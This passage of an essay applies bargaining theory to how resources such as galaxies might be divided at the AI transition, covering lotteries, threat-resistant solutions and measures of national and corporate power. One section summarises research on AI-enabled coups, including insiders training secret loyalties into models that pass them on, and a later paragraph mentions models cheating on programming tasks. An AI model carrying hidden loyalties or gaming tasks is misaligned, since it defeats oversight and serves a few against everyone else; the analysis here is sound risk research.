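Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend bargaining and use a lottery when the parties can't divide what is at stake. In their example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. If a lottery gave each theory an even chance of deciding, the first would save the canaries and the second the giraffes, for an average score of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft scores 18 and 9, so both theories prefer it to the lottery, although neither would choose it alone.

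Sometimes no compromise exists. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. Under a lottery, the person would have a 10% chance of pushing the man. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They offer a variant in which the theories bargain as if the lottery were real, but if bargaining fails, the person does whatever the lottery would most probably have selected. This avoids leaving a killing to chance, but it gives the majority everything whenever bargaining fails.

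For money and other divisible resources, Kaczmarek and colleagues drop the lottery. Each theory starts with a share of the resources in proportion to its credence, and it can spend or trade that share. For example, a donor might be torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If half of the donor's money went to increasing births and half to reducing them, the effects would cancel out. Both theories would do better by agreeing to spend all of it on malaria nets.

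Galaxies are divisible, so this method would start A and B with half each. In the curved example they would then have nothing to trade, and B would keep 50%, compared with 36.9% when they start from a lottery. Both starting points treat the parties equally, yet the choice between them shifts 13% of the resources. The case for a lottery is stronger for decisions that have to be the same everywhere, such as whether to ban the creation of certain kinds of minds.

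### What the mathematics supports

In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about voting methods that may use chance. It assumes at least three options and voters who are never indifferent between two of them. If no voter can ever gain by lying about their preferences, and the method never picks an option when there is another that everyone prefers, then the method must be a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed chance of deciding alone. Voters have no reason to lie under this method because whoever is drawn gets the option they named. The chances need not be equal, so the theorem supports drawing lots but doesn't show that the draw should be fair.

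The economist Joel Sobel introduced a related condition for bargaining in 1981, known as midpoint domination. The midpoint is the average of the outcomes in which each party in turn takes as much as it can while leaving the others their disagreement payoffs. A bargaining rule satisfies the condition if it always gives every party at least its midpoint payoff. The idea is that parties with equal bargaining ability should do no worse by negotiating than by drawing lots.

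Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that the Nash solution is the only rule that selects a single outcome and satisfies both midpoint domination and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Midpoint domination, a condition about drawing lots, replaces Nash's conditions of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Like Nash's proof, Moulin's starts by rescaling the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution is (1, 1) and the feasible set fits inside a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the whole triangle were feasible, the midpoint would be (1, 1), and midpoint domination would select it because no other point in the triangle gives both parties at least 1. By independence, (1, 1) is also the solution for the smaller set.

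*An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (de Clippel 2004) replaces independence with the requirement that if the parties would reach a certain agreement, they should still reach it after the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. Together with midpoint domination, this requirement also leaves only the Nash solution, given a mild technical condition when there are more than two parties. De Clippel argues that random dictatorship's only flaw is that it wastes possible gains, and that most bargaining solutions are ways of sharing those gains.

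These theorems don't justify replacing the actual disagreement point with a fair draw. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and could secure 60 and 10 without a deal. A can take at most 90 while leaving B its 10, and B can take at most 40 while leaving A its 60. The average of 90/10 and 60/40 is 75/25, the same division that follows from their bargaining power. Midpoint domination treats the parties equally only in how they share what lies beyond their fallbacks. Someone who wants a draw for all 100 units needs a moral argument, such as Rawls's or Scanlon's, for ignoring the fallbacks.

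### A race is also a lottery

Like a lottery, a winner-take-all race to control space would pick one dictator at random, but each party's chance of winning would depend on its computer chips, money, researchers and weapons. If both parties value resources linearly, a 70% chance of winning for A leads to a 70/30 division.

The curved example shows how much the odds matter. The table gives the smallest share B would accept and B's share under the Nash solution, both as percentages of the resources:

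| Starting point | Least B would accept | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either party | 0 | 33.3 |
| Race that A wins 70% of the time | 9 | 18.6 |
| Fair draw | 25 | 36.9 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Race that B wins 70% of the time | 49 | 59.3 |

If neither party knows who is ahead, the race is effectively a fair lottery, and self-interest alone could lead them to the same terms they would reach with a lottery as the disagreement point, provided they sign early.

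A fair draw also has odds that everyone can check, whereas rivals in a race may each overestimate their chances. If A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning the race, and both have linear values, each demands at least 70 of the 100 units, so they can't agree on a division. This seems to be a practical advantage of the draw, but it helps only if the parties have already agreed to disregard their chances in the race.

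### Who enters, and with what odds

When a person is unsure which moral theory is right, the lottery can set each theory's odds by how much the person believes it. There is no similar basis for setting the odds when parties divide space. A lottery between the United States and China might give each country a 50% chance, or it might set the odds by population, which would give the United States about a one in five chance. If the parties' values are linear, each party's final share equals its chance of winning, so any inequality in the odds carries over to the shares.

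One ticket per person is the obvious choice for people who believe in equal standing. For people with linear values, this lottery leads to the same result as an equal division. People with satiable values gain the most from bargaining. Someone who would be content with one star gets almost nothing from a one-in-ten-billion chance of owning everything. By Ord's figures, giving every such person a star would use at most one star in a hundred billion, so nearly everyone could do far better than under the lottery.

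A party might also try to improve its odds by entering the draw several times. The weighted Nash solution prevents this if the copies share the original chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that when a theory with 40% credence splits into two identical versions with 20% each, the result stays the same, because multiplying two copies of the gain, each raised to the power 0.2, gives the gain raised to the power 0.4. But if every new entrant gets a full ticket, a company with one rival could raise its chance from a half to two thirds by splitting in two. Giving tickets to people instead of organisations stops companies from doing this, but not people who can copy themselves.

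### When one party's victory would be terrible for the others

The most serious objection is that a lottery can reward a party for being willing to harm the losers. Suppose B would use a victory to torment A, and A finds that as bad as owning everything is good. B gets almost no extra satisfaction from this, so B's expectation from a fair draw is still 50, but A's is now half of 100 plus half of −100, or zero. Bargaining from (0, 50) gives A 25 units and B 75. B gets 25 more units than it would from an equal split, only because it would torment A if it won.

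Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, objected to a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which delegates for all of humanity bargain with a random dictator as the disagreement point. In his thought experiment, a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. To avoid even a small chance of that outcome, the other delegates agree to a lesser punishment that is still horrific. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Suppose heaven is worth 1 and hell −100, and 1% of people would create a hell for the rest while the other 99% would create a heaven. The draw is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to everyone else, which is worse than nothing, so they would gain by giving up the entire future to avoid it. He considers this more than enough reason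 to reject the random-dictator point.

People who weren't cruel could pretend to be. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a draw that takes place, where anyone who names a terrible future they don't want might get it. When the draw is only a starting point for bargaining, lying carries little risk.

Cederborg's remedy is to ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of counting it. This would exclude plainly sadistic preferences, but a fanatic might sincerely believe that punishment saves the victim's soul, and somebody would have to decide whether his wish to punish her counts as concern.

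Another remedy is to limit what the winner may do. The draw could be for resources only, with a guarantee that nobody may harm the losers. In the example of B's cruelty, this brings the disagreement point back to (50, 50). The limit resembles the one in the definition of midpoint domination, where each dictator must leave the others a minimum. But the parties then have to agree on the minimum before they can use the lottery. Protection from torture is easy to defend, but if A could insist that the minimum also include the 60 units it can already secure, the lottery would again produce 75/25.

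### One draw or many

The result also depends on how many decisions each draw settles. In the curved example, with even odds in every draw, B gets 36.9% after bargaining if a single draw covers all the galaxies. Two separate draws, each for half the galaxies, give B a better chance of getting at least something, and B's share after bargaining rises to 43.1%. With a separate draw for every galaxy, each party would almost certainly win close to half of them, and B would end up with about 50%.

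Bargaining over each question separately can cause a different problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two theories, one on which where the money goes matters most and one on which not killing matters most. If she takes the choices one at a time, there is nothing to trade, so she tosses a coin for each, which scores 0 on average under both theories. If she takes them together, she can follow each theory on the question that matters more under it, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, because nobody can consider all the decisions of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary to them.

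Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should group together whatever decisions they can make now. Jenny can easily settle both questions together, so she should. In a treaty over space, this would mean negotiating all the foreseeable issues at once and leaving the rest for later. That seems sensible for bargaining, but it doesn't settle how many draws to imagine at the start, since negotiators could consider one draw or 20 billion equally well. A would want a single draw and B would want many, and they would have to resolve that before they had a disagreement point to bargain from.

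## How unequal power could be at the AI transition

If A and B have linear values and would do equally well without a deal, dividing by power gives the same 50/50 result as dividing equally. The choice between those views matters more as the outcomes A and B would get without a deal become more unequal. A disagreement point is hypothetical, so nobody can measure it directly, but people do measure much of what it would depend on: who has the leading AI models and the chips to run them, who has weapons, who owns capital, whose work others need, and who can reach space.

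### Chips and leading models

Computing capacity is the easiest of these to count, because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and customs records show where the chips go next. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that the United States had 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China had about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. The American lead is still growing. The United States took 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese report on the same data (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

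Chinese manufacturers seem unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Smuggling has given China more computing power than its own factories' output might suggest. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's computing power at the end of 2025.

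Chinese developers have nevertheless kept their best models within months of the American ones, so the gap in AI capabilities has so far been smaller than the gap in chips. That may change once AI can do most jobs, because a country with seven times the computing power could then run seven times as many AI systems working as engineers and weapons designers.

Some leading AI companies own little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the best-funded developers together used less than half, although their share could become much larger within a few years. A lab that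 rents its chips has a weaker fallback than the quality of its models would lead one to expect, because the chips' owners could cut it off, or a government could order them to.

### Weapons, and the people who have to use them

The United States accounted for 37% of world military spending in 2024 and China for about 12%, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The gap between their fallbacks is probably smaller than the gap in spending. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, against roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile, but if a few dozen survived an American attack, they could destroy the largest American cities. As long as that is true, the disagreement point in a war is closer to (5, 5) than to (60, 10), and a larger budget or better chips add little to either side's bargaining power.

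Power could also concentrate inside a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought point out that anyone who seizes power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that these people can refuse. AI systems that do the same work might not. A head of state could replace troops with machines that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helps build. A small group could keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers audit their models for hidden loyalties and that no single person control access to the strongest ones.

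Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts in a reply to *On Owning Galaxies* that a chief executive could do this easily. The executive would have to replace the staff who shape the models' goals with accomplices, who would need to be very skilled because a mistake could be catastrophic. The group would then have to keep months of retraining secret and be so far ahead that no government or rival company could respond. Another participant answered that a whole company might agree to put its own interests ahead of everyone else's, which would require no internal conspiracy. Most of Alexander's obstacles are also people who might object, and there will be fewer of those people if companies hand the work of shaping models' goals to AI.

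### Workers and owners

People get a smaller share in a bargain when others stop needing their work. Suppose a firm and its workers produce 100 units together, and each side would get 10 without the other. They divide the surplus equally, so each gets 50. Then machines become able to do the work at a cost of 20 units. The firm's fallback rises to 80, only 10 units of surplus remain, and the split becomes 85/15. If the machines' cost falls to 5 and the workers can't find jobs elsewhere, the disagreement point is (95, 0) and the workers get 2.5, even though they are as good at their jobs as before.

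In American businesses outside farming, pay and benefits were 53.8% of output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. For most of the second half of the twentieth century, the share was above 60%. Much of the fall happened before companies could buy AI that replaced workers, so it is weak evidence of what AI will do. Still, workers will start the transition with a smaller share of output than earlier generations had.

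If wages disappeared, most people would have little else to fall back on. According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of adults own about three quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half own about 2%. That poorest half would then depend on votes, where they have them, and on other people's goodwill.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might end up with nearly everything without attacking anyone. At present, large and small economies can grow at similar rates, so their relative sizes change slowly. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores a simple model in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so that its output at time t is

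Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is the same for everyone. Take two economies that start at 60 and 40 and don't trade. By the time the larger one has grown to 600, the smaller has reached only 100, and the larger one's share of the total has gone from 60% to 86%. When the larger one reaches 6,000, the smaller is at 118 and has less than 2%.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other 75% could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To outgrow the rest of the world alone, it would need more than half of world output, which Forethought considers plausible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. But the argument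 requires AI to speed up growth far more than most economists expect.

Forethought's main doubt is that countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent, and the leader's own companies would willingly help them. For example, an American company would want to sell AI advice to German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban a lot of profitable trade. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

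A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected secrets to become much easier to keep. If AI systems do all the research, no human needs to know the results, so foreign spies have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

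Members of a potential winning bloc might also hold back for fear of being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. This fear seems a weak protection against a single country, whose government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

A company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines one with $1 trillion of machines and a nine-month lead, in a world with about $400 trillion of physical capital. To match that before its lead ran out, the company would have to double its stock every month. Forethought originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI matches human workers, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion at the end of its lead. Forethought has since said that faster doubling is more plausible than it first thought, because the AI doing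 the work might be far better than human workers.

### Access to space

A country with 90% of world output would not keep that share forever if others could catch up. It might keep it if it first used its lead to take 90% of the solar system's energy, which depends on what each country can launch into space.

The Aerospace Corporation (2026), a nonprofit that advises the American government, identifies two companies that are spending heavily on a new generation of very large rockets, SpaceX with Starship and Blue Origin with New Glenn. Both are American. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space, for example with the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden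 Dome, the American missile-defence system.

The ability to block other people's launches probably matters more than having 99% of launch capacity. If machines in space could build more machines from asteroids, a rival with 1% of launch capacity could send up a small factory and let it grow. But the leader would have a head start in building such factories, first choice of scarce orbits, and more chances to learn from failures. Rivals could answer a blockade by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means of dominating space but hold back from using them.

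Launch sites are also a nearer limit. *Scrubbed* (Colvin, Kim and Rao, 2026) reports that American demand already exceeds 180 orbital launches a year and is straining launch sites, which take years to build. Launch capacity may also belong more to SpaceX than to the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that relying on a single launch provider reduces the government's bargaining power. SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI and Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

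On 3 November 2026, President Trump issued *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (The White House, 2026), which proclaims that the solar system and everything beyond it are "the province of all humans" and open to permanent settlement by American citizens. It also refers to "American space superiority for all eternity". The proclamation provides no direction or funding (Smith, 2026, *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”*). Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that its wording is consistent with the Outer Space Treaty and doesn't legally make space a global commons. Cowing (2026), in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*, asked what it added to existing treaties.

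It adds very little to what the United States could secure without an agreement, since it claims no territory and pays for no rockets. But other governments can learn from it what the country with the most launch capacity hopes to do. The headline of a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特朗普单方面宣布把太空开放给美国移民* (2026), described Trump as unilaterally opening space to American settlers.

### Deals made before power shifts

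Suppose that A and B could each secure 40 of the 100 units today, and that a fight would waste the other 20. They agree to take 50 each. Then A gains power and could secure 90 without a deal, while B could secure only 1. The surplus from a deal is now 9 units, and splitting it evenly would give A 94.5 and B 5.5. Keeping the first deal would leave A with 50 units when it could take 90, and B can foresee this before signing.

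The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides would prefer a lasting 50/50 deal to a fight, but A can't bind itself to keep the deal once nobody can force it to. B may therefore attack while it still can, accepting 40 units instead of waiting for 5.5.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) attributes the danger of war to shifts in power that are large and fast compared with what fighting would waste. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. B can permanently secure 40 by fighting now, but if B doesn't fight, A will be able to take 90 later. No division can satisfy both, because that would require 130 units. If A would later be able to take only 55, giving A 57 and B 43 would satisfy both.

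A might try to pay B in advance. Suppose a fraction s of the total value arrives before power shifts, and A lets B have all of it. B then expects

100s + 5.5(1 − s)

which is more than 40 only if s is above 36.5%. This could work for something that pays out early, like an oil field. Almost all of the value of distant galaxies would arrive long after the AI transition, so A has almost nothing from them to offer in time.

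Uncertainty about who will pull ahead makes an early attack less attractive. If B has an even chance of being the one who rises to 90, it gets 50 units on average even if nobody keeps the first deal, which is better than fighting for 40. B does better to attack once its chance of pulling ahead falls below about 39%. Even an accurate test of which country had the better AI could therefore lead the country that was behind to attack.

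History gives some support to this theory. In 1914 some German leaders favoured war partly because they expected Russia to be too strong for them by 1917. But between 1945 and 1949 the United States alone had nuclear weapons, knew that this would not last, and did not attack the Soviet Union. A declining power may decide that a war would do it too much damage, or that starting one would be wrong. B might also sabotage A's data centres, which takes fewer resources than war and is easier to deny, so the restraint of the 1940s gives only limited reassurance that B would not act against A.

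The parties could make a deal more durable by dividing the sources of power as well as the distant resources. If B kept enough chips, factories and rockets, A would never reach 90. Fearon described the opposite danger, in which each concession of strategic territory makes the next harder to refuse. An agreement that let one country build all the early industry in space would have this problem even if it promised the others many galaxies. AI systems that enforce a treaty could remove the need to trust A, but A and B would have to install them while B was still strong enough to insist. Forethought suggests that the prospect of American dominance could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens.

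### Whether today's property would survive

Buying shares is also an early deal with a party that may become much stronger. An investor gives the company money now and relies on courts to make it pay later. If the company or its AI systems become more powerful than the courts, the investor is in B's position.

*On Owning Galaxies*, posted in January 2026, argues that property has always depended on somebody's power to enforce it. The Aztecs lost their gold to the Spanish, who had better weapons. An AI system that could keep the universe would have no reason to hand it over because of an entry in a government database. Even if many AI systems respected each other's property, they might not respect humans' property, much as humans ignore the territory that dogs mark. A benevolent AI might not help investors either, since it would have little reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that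 existed when it took over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom *Dos Capital* quotes, called the assumption that human property rights will last "huge, bizarre, and unflagged".

Alexander agrees that property might not survive, but thinks it could. Companies train their models to follow written rules, such as serving users well and obeying the law. If that training keeps working as AI improves, governments and markets could continue without interruption. A critic objected that today's models still cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't really absorbed the rules. Alexander replied that if humanity survives at all, somebody will have found a kind of training that works, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't be this one. That is a fair point about futures in which people survive to own anything, but we would still need to estimate how likely those futures are.

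In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi presents property as a stable way for people to coordinate. He wants AI systems to own property too, so that they would have something to lose if anyone undermined the property system. He makes a historical case for property in *The case for AI property rights*, pointing out that the Nordic social democrats gave up their plan to abolish private property before they took power, and that even the Soviet Union came to accept a limited form of it. The most determined attempt to abolish it, in Cambodia in the 1970s, was disastrous.

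These examples are better evidence that property will exist than that today's owners will keep theirs. Russian landlords lost their estates in 1917, and the property rights the Soviet Union later granted to other people did not help them. Something similar could happen with galaxies. One participant in the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies* imagined that the people in control of the first superintelligent AI might settle their differences by dividing the universe, with later AI systems guarding the borders. That would be a secure form of property, but another participant saw no reason for such a group to divide it according to shareholdings in the company. An equal split among themselves would be more natural.

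For someone who owns 1% of the leading AI company and has no other power, the disagreement point could therefore be a fortune or nothing. If existing property rights do survive, the early winners might keep their advantage permanently. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a possible future without social mobility, in which people are important because an uncle once worked at OpenAI.

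### Signs that power is concentrating

A developer's or country's lead in AI is more informative than its share of chips. A disagreement point like (90, 1) is some way off if competitors still match each new model within months, but much closer if the delay grows to a year and keeps growing. Outsiders could miss a growing lead because a company can keep its best model for its own use and sell a weaker one, so the comparison has to include models that nobody can buy. Another warning sign would be one lab's share of the world's computing power rising towards half, from the 10 to 15% that OpenAI was using.

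A country trying to outgrow the others would have to give up sales to them. American export controls already limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Forethought sees this as the possible beginning of an attempt by a bloc of allies to outgrow other countries. A ban on selling AI services and robots to friendly democracies would be much stronger evidence of such an attempt, since it would lose the leader money and have little military purpose. A nine-month lead would also give a much larger advantage if robots and factories could build more of themselves fast enough to double capital every month rather than every year.

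The most important military change would be a defence that could stop nearly all of a rival's nuclear missiles, because the rival's fallback depends on being able to retaliate. Denying other countries access to orbit would also be important. Within a country, the number of people who would have to cooperate in a coup is a better indicator of how unequal power is than the size of the army. That number could fall quickly if one office gained command of automated police and troops and nobody else could inspect their instructions.

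Labour's share of income will probably be a late indicator of workers' loss of bargaining power. Wages can hold up while companies still need people for a few essential jobs, then drop once machines can do those too. Strikes may show the loss earlier. If a large strike no longer interrupts production, workers have already lost much of their bargaining power, even if their pay hasn't fallen.

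## Whether dividing by power rewards threats and races

If a party's share depends on the disagreement point, the party has a reason to change that point before the talks begin. It can threaten to make disagreement worse for the other side, or build up its own strength. Either can take a lot of resources, and much of what is used adds nothing to what the parties have to divide.

### Choosing a threat before bargaining

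Nash left threats out of his 1950 paper and added them in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In the later model, each party first commits to a threat, which it will carry out if the talks fail. The parties then learn each other's threats and bargain from the disagreement point those threats would produce. Since both can foresee the bargain, each chooses the threat that will most improve its own share.

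Suppose A and B can share 100 units by agreement, and each would get 40 without one. If they divide the surplus of 20 equally, each ends up with 50. Now suppose A can commit itself to attack B if the talks fail, which would leave A with 30 and B with nothing. The surplus is then 70, and dividing it equally gives A 65 and B 35. A gains 15 units without attacking, even though carrying out the attack would leave it with 10 fewer units than if the talks failed and it did not attack.

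B may have the same weapon. If every attack costs the attacker 10 units and the victim 40, the possibilities are:

| | Disagreement point | Division | Lost if the talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | (40, 40) | 50/50 | 20 |
| A threatens | (30, 0) | 65/35 | 70 |
| Both threaten | (−10, −10) | 50/50 | 120 |

Each side does better by threatening, no matter what the other does, so both threaten. The division is the same as before, but they would now lose six times as much if bargaining broke down.

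In general, if carrying out a threat would make the threatener lose c units and the victim lose h, making the threat moves (h − c)/2 units from the victim to the threatener. The threatener gains whenever the victim would lose more than the threatener would, and gains more from a weapon that would do the victim greater harm with c unchanged.

Nash saw that this depends on commitment. A would rather not attack once the talks have failed, so B can ignore the threat unless something compels A to carry it out. *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (Houba and Wen, 2007) studies bargaining without such a commitment. The parties take turns to make offers, as in Rubinstein's model, and after each rejected offer they choose how to treat each other until the next one, as when a union decides whether to strike. Carrying out a costly threat can then be rational, because a party that backs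 down can expect worse terms later. But models of this kind generally have many equilibria, and in some of them the parties agree late or never, even though they are fully informed.

Real negotiators sometimes carry out threats. The economists Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy found that about one in ten large American wage negotiations between 1970 and 1989 led to a strike. Most strikes leave both sides in business, but a war over the solar system might destroy one side or both.

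In 2013 Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai extended Nash's idea to any game in which two parties can pay each other in a common currency. Their cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, gives A

½ max(u_A + u_B) + ½ maxmin(u_A − u_B)

and gives B the same with a minus sign in the middle. The first term is half of the most the parties could produce together. The second comes from an imaginary fight in which A tries to get as far ahead of B as possible and B tries to prevent it. In the example, the most they can produce is 100 and A's best lead is 30, so A gets 50 + 15 = 65.

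### The objection that such threats exist only because they work

Kalai and Kalai proved that only the CoCo value satisfies a short list of axioms. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, rejects the axiom that a party never loses by having more options. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. Giving that car a steering wheel makes its driver worse off, because the opponent can now demand that they take turns swerving.

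Diffractor argues that it matters why someone is dangerous. B might reasonably concede a lot to A if A's weapon would fire without anyone choosing it unless B made a concession. That doesn't mean B should concede when A could simply leave the weapon alone. A prefers 40 units to 30, so its only reason to commit to the attack is that B is known to concede. If talks sometimes failed, A would start to regret its choice of fallback.

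The proposed remedy is to accept only disagreement points that both parties would stick to. Diffractor suggests a correlated equilibrium, which is a plan that nobody would gain by departing from. The plan may depend on a shared random signal, such as a traffic light. In the example, this rules out the attack because A does better without it. The disagreement point returns to (40, 40) and the division to 50/50.

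This works well when there is only one such plan. In the game of chicken there are several, including one where A always swerves and one where B always does, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. With more than two parties, what a coalition could secure by itself is also unclear, because it depends on whether everyone else unites against it.

One commenter replied that a commitment to drive straight ahead can be rational. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance should compare the results of each one, and threatening does better if enough people give in. In the example, A gets 65 if it threatens and B concedes, 30 if it threatens and B refuses, and 50 if it makes no threat. A therefore does better on average by threatening if B concedes more than 57% of the time.

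The same reasoning supports a policy of refusing threats. If A knows that B will refuse at least 43% of threats, A has nothing to gain by making one. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed responding to unfair offers in general in a similar way, by accepting them just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. Someone who thinks 50/50 is fair would accept a 60/40 offer in the proposer's favor slightly less than five times in six, so the proposer expects a little under 50.

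Refusal deters A only if A believes beforehand that B will refuse. Otherwise B gives up 35 units by refusing and prevents nothing. If A has irrevocably committed to attack and B to refuse, the attack happens, even though both policies looked rational when the parties chose them. I think the commenter is right that rationality alone doesn't rule out threats.

 

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, keeps the cooperative half of the CoCo formula and replaces the fight. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". Each party in turn imagines moving first against an opponent who will simply do whatever is best for itself. The first mover picks an action, then pays the opponent just enough to do what is best for the two of them combined. Whatever is left over is the surplus that the first mover can extract. With S_A and S_B for the most that each could extract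 this way, A gets

½ max(u_A + u_B) + ½ (S_A − S_B)

To apply this to A and B, suppose the 100 units come from a joint project that pays each of them 50 if both take part. If A takes part, the total is 100 and B can get 50 for itself, so A can extract 50. If A attacks, the total is only 30 and B gets nothing, so A can extract only 30. The attack therefore doesn't help A bargain. B can also extract 50, and they divide the 100 units equally.

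Diffractor proved that the ROSE value wastes nothing, gives each party at least what it could guarantee itself, and changes only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. The most important result about threats is that nobody's ROSE value changes if every party gets a button that destroys any amount of another party's utility without reducing its own. In the special case where one party acts and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms.

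The proof about buttons covers only unconditional harm. Suppose A builds a weapon that fires unless B hands over all 100 units. B gets nothing whether it refuses or gives in, so A can now extract 100, and the ROSE division becomes 75/25, which is worse for B than the 65/35 under the CoCo value. But A gains nothing under the ROSE value by making the weapon more harmful. If firing it would leave B at −100 instead of 0, the CoCo value would give A 115, so B would hand over all 100 units and 15 more, while the ROSE division would stay at 75/25. If both parties have such weapons, the ROSE division returns to 50/50.

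When the parties can't pay each other, a bargaining problem can also have several ROSE solutions, and the parties then have to bargain over which to use. All of these solutions leave both parties at least as well off as the random-dictator point, where a fair draw picks which party decides. The ROSE value can also leave contributors with very little. As one reader pointed out, a baker whose only alternative is to throw a loaf away would get about a cent for it, and would have to agree on a price before baking to recover the cost of the flour.

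A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a threat. If A can steal B's gold, and B can defend it at some cost to both, B's promise to fight formally resembles extortion. Most people would call it self-defence because they think the gold belongs to B. Nobody owns the galaxies yet, so the parties can't appeal to ownership, and they may need a moral baseline like Gauthier's to tell threats from self-defence.

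### What carried-out threats could cost

Threats matter more when the parties care about what happens to others. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be if Alice had never existed.

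Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small risk of carried-out threats could remove most of the future's expected value. Their argument depends on bad outcomes weighing more than good ones. Some moral views give suffering extra weight, and others limit how good the future can be but not how bad. A given amount of resources might also be able to produce more misery than it could happiness. Suppose that 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats, and that each unit used this way does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. The good adds up to 99 and the harm to 100, so the future as a whole is worse than nothing.

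Someone who weighs good and bad equally would lose only about 2% in the same example, so the conclusion depends heavily on the moral view. It also depends on how often parties would carry out threats, which nobody has estimated. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't studied threats in depth and that little has been written publicly about them, partly because spreading knowledge of the subject might encourage threats. They still think preventing threats is worth a considerable sacrifice.

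Threats that always succeed also do damage, because people with good values may be less willing to threaten others and so could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. A law against extortion would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every party would agree to one or that it would last. The researcher Tobias Baumann has suggested a technical defence, in which an AI system adopts an additional goal about something harmless, such as preventing anyone from making platinum spheres of a certain size. An extortionist would then threaten to make these spheres rather than to cause suffering. This works only if the extortionist believes that the new goal is genuine.

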